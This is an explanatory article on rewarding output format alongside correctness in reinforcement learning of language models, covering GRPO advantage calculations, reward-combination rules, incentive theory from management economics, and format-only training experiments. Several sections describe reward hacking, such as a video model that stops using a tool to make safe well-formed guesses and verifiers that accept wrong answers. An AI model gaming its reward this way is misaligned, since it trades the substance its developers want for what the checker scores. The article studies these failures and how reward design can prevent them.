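# Rewarding format alongside correctness: when language models and organizations comply in form but not in substance

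## What a format reward is and why developers use one

A format reward is the part of a language model's training score that an output earns for having a required form, whatever its content. The form might be a final answer inside a box or reasoning between a pair of tags. Developers usually add this reward to an accuracy reward, which an output earns when its final answer matches a reference answer or passes a test. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in January 2025, and many later projects copied the method. The worry is that a model may learn surface conformity, meaning that it meets the visible, checkable requirements of a task without the substance they were meant to secure, such as a correct answer or real reasoning.

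Suppose a model gets the question "What is 17 × 24?" with an instruction to put the final answer in a box. The right answer is 408. The model answers four times, and each reward is worth one point.

| Output | Accuracy reward | Format reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408, in a box | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 408, in plain text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 398, in a box | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 398, in plain text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum gives a correct answer without a box the same score as a wrong answer with one, provided the scoring software can find the unboxed 408. The program that finds the answer is called the answer extractor, and many extractors search only inside the box. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) used an extractor of this kind for maths problems. It pulls out the boxed expression, and another program then tests whether that expression is mathematically equivalent to the reference. With such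 an extractor, the boxed 398 scores one point and the unboxed 408 scores zero.

### How a reward changes the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The training software gives the model a prompt, samples several outputs, and scores each with a verifier, which is a program or model that assigns rewards. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A long training run repeats this process thousands of times.

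Training with a verifier that checks something definite is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct final answers, passed unit tests, proof checkers and simulator scores among the things a verifier can use. The older alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its scores from a model trained on people's preferences.

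A common algorithm for the update is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trained a second network of about the same size as the model to predict rewards, and judged each output against the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and judges each output against the others in its group. The result is the output's advantage:

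$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of outputs sampled for one question, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of output *i*, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is its advantage. The mean and standard deviation are taken over all *G* rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are identical, and *OR Else* (2026) points out that implementations also follow different conventions for the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which the outputs' rewards hardly vary.

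When the accuracy reward is used alone, the formula gives the two correct answers to 17 × 24 an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1. Under the equal-weight sum, the boxed 408 gets +1.41, the unboxed 398 gets −1.41, and the other two get zero, so the update neither encourages the correct unboxed answer nor discourages the wrong boxed one. If the extractor reads only the box, the rewards become 2 for the boxed 408, 1 for the boxed 398 and 0 for both unboxed answers. The boxed 398 then has an advantage of +0.30 and the unboxed 408 has −0.90, so training makes the wrong boxed answer more likely and the correct unboxed one less likely.

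Making the format reward small fixes this example but not every case. If a question is so hard that all four outputs are wrong and only one is boxed, accuracy alone gives four zeros, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With a format reward, the boxed wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73. Ignoring the tiny constant, this is true whether the format reward is worth one point or a tenth of a point, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the reward. *Mental-R1* (2026), on training a model for mental health assessment, states the general rule that the relative weight of the two rewards matters only in groups where both vary. Once every output in a group complies, subtracting the mean removes the bonus they all share, and only accuracy still affects what the model learns.

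In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. When a boxed wrong answer gets a positive advantage, training therefore reinforces the faulty arithmetic along with the box. The errors differ across questions while the box recurs, so boxing the answer should be what the model learns most reliably, although the formula does not guarantee this.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero reward

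DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run that began with a base model, one trained only to continue text, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. A short template told the model to put its reasoning between think tags and its answer between answer tags. Each training step sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions. The accuracy reward was rule-based, comparing the boxed answer with the reference for maths and running the code against test cases for competition programming. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight.

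DeepSeek gives a different reason for each requirement. The box is part of the accuracy reward and allows answers to be checked reliably by rule. The think tags are part of the format reward, and DeepSeek wanted them for interpretability and later analysis because they mark where the reasoning starts and stops. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also tended to mix English and Chinese, so to improve readability in its successor, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a separate language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the target language.

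DeepSeek says in the introduction to the same paper that the reward depends only on correct final answers, which omits the format reward. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Both rewards were used throughout, so we can't tell from this rise what the format reward contributed.

DeepSeek chose rules over a learned scoring model to avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without getting better, or while getting worse, at what the reward was meant to measure. The company encountered this problem at a later stage, when it used a learned model to score answers for helpfulness. The helpfulness score rose as training continued, while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

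### Who still uses format rewards, and how they combine them

Developers were still using format rewards in late 2026, including at large scale. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model with the original recipe, a 0-or-1 accuracy reward plus a 0-or-1 format reward for think and answer tags. *Audio-R1* (October 2026) adds a weighted format reward for the same tags to train a model on audio questions. Kazakov and Javat (November 2026) penalize empty reasoning, repetition and invented dialogue turns, and keep this part of the reward smaller than the accuracy part to prevent reward hacking. DeepSeek's current practice is less clear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mentions length penalties and rule-based verifiers in training the specialist models behind its latest series, but no separate format reward. That account builds on an earlier pipeline, though, so the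 omission is only weak evidence that DeepSeek has stopped using one.

Projects differ in how they combine the format reward with the reward for correctness. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for following the format. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same amounts but grades the answer only if the format is right. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends multiplying the two rewards, so that following the format earns nothing by itself. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) has no format reward, but its extractor reads only the text between the answer tags, and a response earns 0 unless that text matches the correct answer.

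| Rule | Right, in format | Right, not in format | Wrong, in format | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, extractor finds any answer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small bonus (*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Form checked before grading (*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*) | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Accuracy multiplied by format (*What Broke & Why*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
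| Accuracy only, strict extractor (*Open-Reasoner-Zero*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical because a strict extractor already makes the reward depend on correct format. A developer who uses one gets the same result as multiplying the two rewards, without adding a format reward. *InftyThink+* (2026) similarly argues that a separate format reward would be largely redundant in a system that reasons in rounds, because software must parse each output to build the next prompt and a malformed output ends the attempt. It adds that a separate format reward might pull training toward filling in the template.

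A separate format reward is probably most useful at the start of training. If a base model almost never produces the required box, a strict extractor gives zeros to nearly everything, including correct answers, and GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from. A format bonus trains the model to use the box so that its correct answers can be rewarded. It is less clear how often developers face this problem. With a suitable prompt, the base model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* already produced well-formed outputs with high probability, and it soon learned the rest from the accuracy reward alone.

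### Three purposes of a required format

Developers require a format for three different purposes, and the same pair of tags may serve more than one of them.

One reason developers use format rewards is to make outputs easier to score. *Magistral* (2025), which describes training a reasoning model for maths and code, says its format rules make the answer easier to extract. A maths response must contain a box, and a code response must contain a marked code block. An output that breaks the rules gets 0 and is not graded further, while one that follows them gets 0.1 and goes on to be graded. The format matters here only because it helps with extraction, so a better extractor would make some of the rules unnecessary.

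Developers also use format rewards to make the output more useful to the people or programs that work with it after training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics students, reports that under an accuracy reward alone the model often stopped after giving the correct answer, without explaining enough for a student to follow. The developers therefore added a format reward that rises with the length of the final explanation and with its share of the whole output. Length is only a rough measure of a good explanation, but a better answer extractor would not have supplied the missing explanations. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward also makes the output easier to use. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, it kept the language stable and left maths scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly.

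The remaining purpose, rewarding form as a sign that the model reasoned, is the doubtful one. *CLR-voyance* (2026), on training models for hospital decisions, describes an optional reward that counts step labels, numbered lists, bullet points and transition words inside the think tags. It gives full credit once it finds three, so three meaningless bullet points would be enough. The paper's standard reward leaves this one out and combines, with equal weight, two rewards for correct tags and a score from a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model marks as met or unmet. *Mental-R1* requires tags for several stages of reasoning, each appearing once, in order and with something inside, but its format check does not evaluate the content. Models can also show signs of reasoning without being rewarded for them. Tang and colleagues needed a hand-made reward to get structured steps and self-checking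 from a model with 104 billion parameters, but their trillion-parameter model produced both without one.

A model that boxes its wrong answers has done nothing improper, because the extractor needs the box either way. Reward hacking begins when a model gains by pursuing the form at the expense of the task. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes this in a model that answers questions about long videos and can take actions to look at particular frames. With a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped taking actions, because a malformed action forfeited the reward and a well-formed guess was a safe way to earn it. The developers dropped the format reward. Tang and colleagues saw a less clear-cut failure in their 104-billion-parameter model. Under a loose rule that required only the think tags, its outputs grew longer, with garbled text after the answer. The reward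 did not rise, so this was more a gap in the rule than a successful hack. A stricter rule about where an output must end fixed the problem.

A hospital's surgical checklist can serve the same three purposes: an auditor can count the ticks, the team can follow the list in order, and a manager may take a completed sheet as a sign that the team carried out the checks. Only the third purpose depends on whether the team did carry them out, and the manager cannot confirm that from the sheet alone.

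## What theory predicts when the checkable part of a task is rewarded

A format reward has the most influence on questions that a model cannot yet answer, because the outputs then differ in format but not in correctness. Simple calculations show this, as well as when the influence ends and how it can lead a model to stop using a useful tool. Researchers in management and economics studied the same problem in employees decades earlier, and their work helps explain why paying for the checkable part of a task harms the rest only in some cases.

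### When every answer is wrong

Suppose a model produces eight outputs for a hard question. All eight answers are wrong, and five are in the required format. Under the equal-weight sum, those five score 1 and the other three score 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the five get an advantage of about +0.77 and the three get −1.29. The quality of the reasoning has no effect on these numbers. The update reinforces the format, along with anything else the five outputs share. For example, if the model's longer attempts tend to hit the length limit before they reach the answer tags, the update also unintentionally favors shorter attempts.

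More generally, if a share *p* of the outputs is in format and none is right, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{in format}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{not in format}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

A lone formatted output among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, and a lone unformatted one gets −2.65. The sum of the absolute values of all eight advantages is largest when half the outputs comply. It is zero when all eight do, because the bonus they share cancels out. So a 0-or-1 format reward affects training only before compliance is complete, and any lasting harm has to come from habits the model picks up in that period.

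GRPO's division by the standard deviation also hides how many rewards an output earned. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show this in *GDPO* with two outputs and two 0-or-1 rewards. If one output earns nothing, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. Their alternative, GDPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward, adds them up, and then rescales across the whole batch of questions. Before the rescaling, an output that earns both rewards gets +1.41 instead of +0.71.

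GDPO also lets a small weight on the format reward reduce that reward's effect. In the group of eight wrong answers, GRPO gives the formatted outputs an advantage of +0.77 at any weight. GDPO applies the weight after computing the advantage, so a weight of a tenth reduces +0.77 to about +0.08. The later rescaling affects every question in the batch alike, so this group still counts for less than groups with some right answers.

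### Why only the differences between rewards matter

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, give a more general analysis. They consider a reward of α for a correct answer, β for a wrong answer in the right format, and γ for anything else. A model writes some reasoning *z* and then an answer. The expected reward after that reasoning is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid z] = \gamma + (\alpha-\beta)\,P(\text{correct}\mid z) + (\beta-\gamma)\,P(\text{in format}\mid z)$$

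Every output receives γ, so the update depends only on α − β, the extra reward for being right, and β − γ, the extra reward for the format. Making β negative does not by itself discourage format-only answers. Setting α, β and γ to 1, −0.5 and −1 trains the model in the same way as setting them to 2, 0.5 and 0, because the gaps are identical. The format reward disappears only when β equals γ.

The update therefore combines two pulls, one toward reasoning that tends to end in a correct answer and one toward reasoning that tends to end in a well-formed answer. Zhou and colleagues show that the weight on each pull is the reward gap multiplied by how often the model already succeeds. Take a reward of 1 for accuracy and a bonus of 0.1 for format, so that α is 1.1, β is 0.1 and γ is 0:

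| Question | Correct now | In format now | Weight on correctness | Weight on format | Format's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 83% |
| Easy | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 14% |

On the hard question, most of the weight goes to the format even though a correct answer earns eleven times as much as a well-formed wrong one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model will tend to hack the reward on problems where accuracy is low and compliance is high. However, when nearly every line of reasoning already ends in the right format, reasoning that leads to the format is just the model's ordinary reasoning, so the format reward has little left to change. Likewise, in the group of eight, the format reward has no effect once all the outputs comply. The risk should be greatest when the format is easy to learn but the model does not yet produce it every time.

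They also derive a correction that divides each reward gap by the model's current success rate, estimated from the batch. With the numbers above, the format's share would be 9% on both questions. The correction can't help when none of the sampled answers is right, because there is no correct output to weight more heavily.

The analysis assumes that every correct answer is in the required format. With a strict extractor this is true by definition, because a correct answer of 408 counts as wrong if it isn't boxed. An extractor that finds answers anywhere allows a fourth kind of output, which is correct but badly formatted, and the three rewards don't cover it.

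### When a safe guess earns more than a useful tool

The calculations so far treat the format as equally easy whatever the model does. But a tool, such as a search engine or a function that fetches video frames, often requires a precisely written call, and more calls mean more chances of an error. Suppose an error forfeits the whole reward. Let *q* be the chance of a format error when the model uses the tool, *a* its accuracy when it uses the tool without an error, *g* its accuracy when it guesses, and *w* the format reward. A guess is always in format. Using the tool earns more on average only if

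$$(1-q)(w+a) > w+g, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w < \frac{(1-q)\,a - g}{q}$$

With *q* = 0.3, *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.25, the tool stops paying once *w* passes one third.

| Format reward *w* | Expected reward with the tool | Expected reward from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

*FrameThinker* gives this incentive as the reason its model stopped taking actions. Even without a format reward, a failed call takes away the model's chance of a correct answer. A format reward increases the loss from the same mistake.

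The threshold also depends on the model's skill with the tool. If practice reduced the error rate to 10%, the tool would be worth using with any format reward below 2. But a model that stops using the tool early gets no more practice with it, so its error rate may never fall. This suggests that developers should teach the tool's syntax first, or keep the format reward small until errors are rare.

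When the format reward is worth a full point, switching from the tool to guessing raises the expected reward from 1.05 to 1.25 but lowers accuracy from 35% to 25%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when reward and correctness diverge in a related setting, where a verifier gives 0 or 1 and sometimes accepts wrong answers. The share of outputs that are correct is the acceptance rate times the share of accepted outputs that are right. Training therefore lowers correctness whenever the loss from more errors among accepted outputs outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of errors among accepted outputs rises from 20% to 40%, the reward rises but the share of correct outputs falls from 40% to 36%.

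Moya and colleagues find two forces behind a growing share of errors. First, wrong answers that the verifier accepts contribute to the update in proportion to how common they already are, which always pushes their share up. Second, an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor these accepted errors even more, or it may work against them. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and they treat training as a smooth process without sampling noise.

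They also prove that the training record alone cannot show whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers, so someone has to check a sample of answers independently. A developer who adds a format reward to a reliable accuracy reward can easily see when format scores rise but accuracy stays flat, provided the two are recorded separately. Recording only their sum would hide this pattern.

### Adding the rewards or making one depend on the other

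The simplest way to combine rewards for format and accuracy is still to add them. *REC-RL* (2026) does this for a model that counts the objects matching a description. Each output gets an accuracy reward, plus one point for format if it puts the reasoning, a predicted range and the final number in the required tags.

The alternative is a gate, which rewards content only if the format is valid. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) uses one for agents that produce spreadsheets, Word documents and reports. A missing or malformed file scores zero, and a valid one gets its rubric score. Without this check, an agent could write plain text into a file with a Word extension and still get partial credit for the text.

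A developer can also reverse the condition: reward accuracy in any format, and add a format bonus only when the answer is right. *What Broke & Why* states the aim of this kind of rule: a wrong answer should score about equally badly whether or not it is well formatted.

These rules treat a correct but badly formatted output very differently. Take another group of eight, with an extractor that finds answers anywhere. One output is right and in format, three are right but not in format, two are wrong but in format, and two are neither. The advantages are:

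| Rule | Right, in format | Right, not in format | Wrong, in format | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | +1.88 | +0.21 | +0.21 | −1.46 |
| Sum with format worth 0.1 | +1.15 | +0.94 | −0.89 | −1.10 |
| Gate | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Format bonus of 1, only if right | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Only the equal-weight sum makes the wrong formatted answers more likely. The gate makes them less likely, but it also makes the three correct unformatted outputs less likely. Without the single output that satisfies both requirements, the gate would score every output zero, and the model would learn nothing from the three correct answers. The conditional bonus rewards those answers and still gives no credit for format alone, but it requires extracting answers from unformatted outputs, which isn't always possible.

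If all the answers are wrong, the gate and the conditional bonus both give every answer zero, so neither produces the format-only update. They also change the choice between guessing and using a tool. With a conditional bonus, using the tool earns (1−*q*)*a*(1+*w*) and guessing earns *g*(1+*w*). The factor 1+*w* cancels, so in the example the tool is worth using whatever the size of the bonus. A gate that gives some reward for passing alone, as Magistral's does, brings back the original inequality, although Magistral's tenth of a point is well below one third.

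A gate makes most sense when a malformed output is useless, as with a document that won't open. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* reports that one small model's training reward rose steadily with the gate, but that without it the reward collapsed after step 40 and the model's outputs became much more random. The paper attributes the collapse to reward hacking, but that explanation is incomplete because a successful hack should raise the measured reward. The falling reward suggests that training became unstable, perhaps because the model had moved toward malformed files.

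When both rewards are 0 or 1, multiplying them is the same as using a gate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows this for rewards that encourage short answers, and finds that the two methods differ when the quality score can take intermediate values. In its tests, gates with a hard threshold made responses too short and lowered task scores, while multiplication shortened responses without lowering task scores.

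Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that making one reward depend on the other works better than adjusting its weight. They trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, which a program can check without understanding the answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped at first. In a model with 7 billion parameters, cutting the weight on length to three quarters or a half barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only cutting it to a quarter made a clear difference.

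Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only for correct answers. This raised accuracy, as the developers wanted, but more answers exceeded the length limit. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, the high school competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. An ordinary format reward, such as one for boxing the answer, may not produce the same gain, because a box doesn't directly restrict the reasoning needed for a correct answer, whereas a length limit can.

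### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the general pattern in a 1975 essay, which he updated with new examples in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995). Universities hope for good teaching but mostly reward research. An insurance company tried to measure the accuracy of its claims payments by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but not overpayments, so new staff soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

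The same company had an attendance rule that resembles a large format reward. Outstanding employees got a 5% raise, and nearly everyone else was rated above average and got 4%. But anyone who was absent or late three times within six months got no raise. Excellent work was therefore worth one percentage point and attendance four or five, and Kerr reports that employees did attend.

Kerr suggests four causes of such systems. Two of them fit format rewards well, since managers are drawn to simple, quantifiable standards and overemphasize behavior that is easy to see. The other two, hypocrisy and putting morality or fairness ahead of efficiency, have no obvious counterpart in a training run.

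Kerr's essay is persuasive as a description, but it tests very little. In one of the few examples with numbers, court-appointed psychiatrists in Broward County, Florida, earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 completed cases in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr doesn't compare Broward with a county that paid the same for both findings, so we can't tell how much the fees mattered.

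Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that rewarding one thing while hoping for another can be sensible, because organizations often have to pursue two contradictory goals at once. This argument fits some format rewards, since a developer may need well-formed outputs for their own sake while also hoping for good reasoning. But it doesn't justify rewarding format when the developer wants only good reasoning and treats the format as a sign of it.

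### When paying for measured work harms unmeasured work

Kerr's examples don't show when rewarding A will reduce B. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, answer this with a mathematical model of an employer and a worker who has several tasks. Their main example is whether a school should pay a bonus for test scores when a teacher teaches both basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which is assumed to be unmeasurable.

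The teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, *t*₁, and thinking skills, *t*₂, at a personal cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The school gains *B*₁ from each extra unit of effort on basic skills and *B*₂ from each extra unit on thinking skills. It pays the teacher a fixed wage plus a bonus *b* per unit of measured performance. In the model, the teacher likes working up to a point, and so puts some effort into thinking skills even though it earns no bonus.

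What matters is how the two tasks interact in the teacher's cost, which the model writes as *C*₁₂. If this is positive, more effort on basic skills makes each further hour on thinking skills more costly, perhaps because the teacher is tired or short of time. Economists call such tasks substitutes. If it is negative, work on one makes the other easier, and the tasks are complements. With *C*₂₂ for how quickly the cost of teaching thinking skills rises, each extra unit of effort on basic skills changes the effort on thinking skills by −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. The best bonus is

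$$b = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The numerator is the direct benefit of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus when the teacher dislikes risk (*r*) and the test is noisy (*σ*²). *C*₁₁ is how quickly the cost of teaching basic skills rises. Suppose *B*₁ is 1, *B*₂ is 2 and the teacher is indifferent to risk, so the denominator is 1. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces 0.3 units of thinking skills, the best bonus is 0.4. If it displaces 0.6 units, the best bonus is −0.2, and the school would do better to discourage test preparation. If it adds 0.3 units of thinking skills, the best bonus is 1.6, which is more than the direct benefit of the measured work.

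Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a home contractor whose attention to detail is essential but can't be measured, while finishing on time can be. Because the contractor can move effort freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort away from detail. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. They recommend putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. A rough equivalent in training would be to teach the format separately with worked examples, or leave it to software, and then reward accuracy alone.

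### Which assumptions fail for a trained model

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this work to AI early on. Its example is a self-driving car, whose designers can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing but would find it hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the comparison into a theorem. They assume that quality has more dimensions than any evaluation covers, and that a model divides a fixed budget of effort among them. The model then puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation misses, which they present as inevitable under any training method. But much of this conclusion follows from assuming a fixed budget, which forces the dimensions to compete. They accept that the distortion weakens when the same effort improves both covered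 and uncovered dimensions.

How much format competes with correctness depends on the format. Putting the answer in a box takes a few tokens and hardly interferes with reasoning. A tight length limit or a rigid template can take up space needed for reasoning, while tags that separate planning from answering might even help. A trained model doesn't get tired or dislike work, so the cost in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has to stand for something else, such as limited output length, limited capacity, or updates for one goal that disturb another. Developers have to find *C*₁₂ by experiment.

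When accuracy has its own reward, it is measured too. But on a question that the model never gets right, every output gets the same accuracy reward, so that reward gives training no direction. Correct reasoning is then effectively unmeasured, like the thinking skills in the teacher example.

The teacher in the economic model also knows the pay scheme and chooses the best response to it. GRPO can reinforce only what the language model happens to produce, so neither a high-reward shortcut nor a better strategy has any effect if it never appears in a sample. Risk aversion has no clear counterpart in training that maximizes average reward, but this matters less, since Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their results do not depend on it.

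A teacher paid a bonus for test scores can keep earning more by raising them further, but a 0-or-1 format reward stops affecting GRPO once all the outputs comply. A reward for length or for the number of reasoning steps has no maximum unless the developer sets one, so it is more like the teacher's bonus and probably riskier than the 0-or-1 reward.

A fixed wage has no useful equivalent in language model training. A teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, but a model that gets the same reward for every output has an advantage of zero on each one, so training does not change it. Any good reasoning the model produces without being rewarded for it comes from its earlier training, and later updates can strengthen or weaken that reasoning.

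## Training runs that reward only the format

In 2025, several teams trained language models with a reward for format alone. Accuracy on maths problems often rose sharply, in some cases almost as much as with an accuracy reward, but in one small test it collapsed. The outcome seems to depend mostly on what the model could already do and why its answers were failing before training.

### A fast gain, then a plateau

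In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two collections of 17,000 and 7,500 problems. One run gave a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference. Another gave the same reward for any box containing valid mathematics, so a boxed 3/2 earned it whether or not it was right, while an empty box earned nothing. They tested the models on competition problems from AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023.

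The two runs had nearly the same accuracy for about the first 15 steps, which produced roughly 85% of the improvement. The format-only run had barely improved further after 100 steps. This fits the earlier calculation that a 0-or-1 format reward loses its effect as compliance approaches 100%. On MATH500, the untrained model already used the right format 87.3% of the time, and format-only training raised this to 96.3%.

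Xin and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models. The scores below are averages over the three tests after training on the larger collection. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the accuracy reward.

| Model | Before | Format only | Accuracy reward | Format-only share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
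| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Meta's Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

To get past the plateau, they added a reward for length, which also needs no reference answers. If *x* is the length of an output as a fraction of the maximum, the reward is

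$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1-(1-2x)^2 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12 \\ 1-2(2x-1)^2 & \text{if } x > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

The length reward rises from 0 for an empty output to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A malformed output gets a total of 0 at best. Once every output has a valid box, the lengths still differ, so GRPO can still reinforce some outputs over others. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, outputs became shorter for the first 30 steps and then grew by 14% while accuracy kept rising. When Xin and colleagues tried a reward that simply increased with length, 52.9% of outputs were reaching the maximum length by step 54, and accuracy suffered.

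The 7B model's average reached 56.8 with the length reward, compared with 53.0 with the accuracy reward. I would not make much of this lead, since AIME has only 30 questions and two of them account for more than half of the lead. The accuracy reward did better on the 72B model and the Llama-based one.

### Where the extra right answers came from

A format reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have been able to produce right answers. Xin and colleagues let the 7B model try each MATH500 problem 64 times, and it got at least one right answer on 94.0% of the problems both before and after format-only training. Training made right answers more frequent but did not raise the share of problems the model could solve within 64 tries.

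They also trained the model without reinforcement learning, by having it imitate only its own outputs that had a valid format. It scored 71.3% on MATH500, compared with 70.1% for the format reward, so selecting well-formed outputs was enough to match reinforcement learning on format.

The size of the gain depends on how the model generates its test answers. The untrained model scored 50.8% on MATH500 when it took the most probable token at every step, and 61.7% with random sampling. Format-only training on the smaller collection added 22 points with the first method and 8 with the second. This is probably partly because always taking the most probable token tends to trap a model in loops. Xin and colleagues saw a lot of repetition at the start of training, including repeated box commands, and it had largely gone after 15 steps.

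Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the failures in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward of 1 whenever the scoring program could extract an answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

| Training | MATH500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Format only, 1,209 problems | 65.0% | 28.7% |
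| Format only, one problem | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Accuracy reward, 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| Accuracy reward, one problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |

Wang and colleagues used another model, QwQ-32B, to check whether the untrained model was solving the problems but leaving its answers unboxed. QwQ-32B found the correct answer somewhere in 35.8% of outputs, almost exactly the score from the ordinary extractor, so the extractor was not missing correct answers. As many as 40% of the untrained model's outputs ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Rewarding an extractable answer trains such a model to finish its response, which it must do before it can give a correct answer.

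Other ways of disrupting the bad habit worked about as well. Twenty steps of training that only made the outputs more varied, with no reward, raised the same model to 63.4% on MATH500. Putting one worked example in the prompt raised the 7B version from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. This beat the 72.6% Xin and colleagues got from format-only training on the larger collection, although the two test setups differ. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more broadly that many reported gains from reinforcement learning are relative to baselines that researchers measured too low, and that training should at least beat a few examples in the prompt.

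### The same reward can strengthen a good or a bad habit

Besides finishing, a format reward can accidentally encourage a model to write code. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any output with a non-empty box, and its MATH500 accuracy rose from 49.4% to 71.4% in 150 steps. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the results itself. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. After training, 93% of its answers contained code. The model got 110 more problems right than before, and 83 of these came from the 152 problems on which it had switched from words to code.

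To test whether the code mattered, Shao and colleagues rewarded a boxed answer only if the output contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping. They don't say exactly why boxed answers and code are linked, but training would make code more common if solutions with code produced a boxed answer more often.

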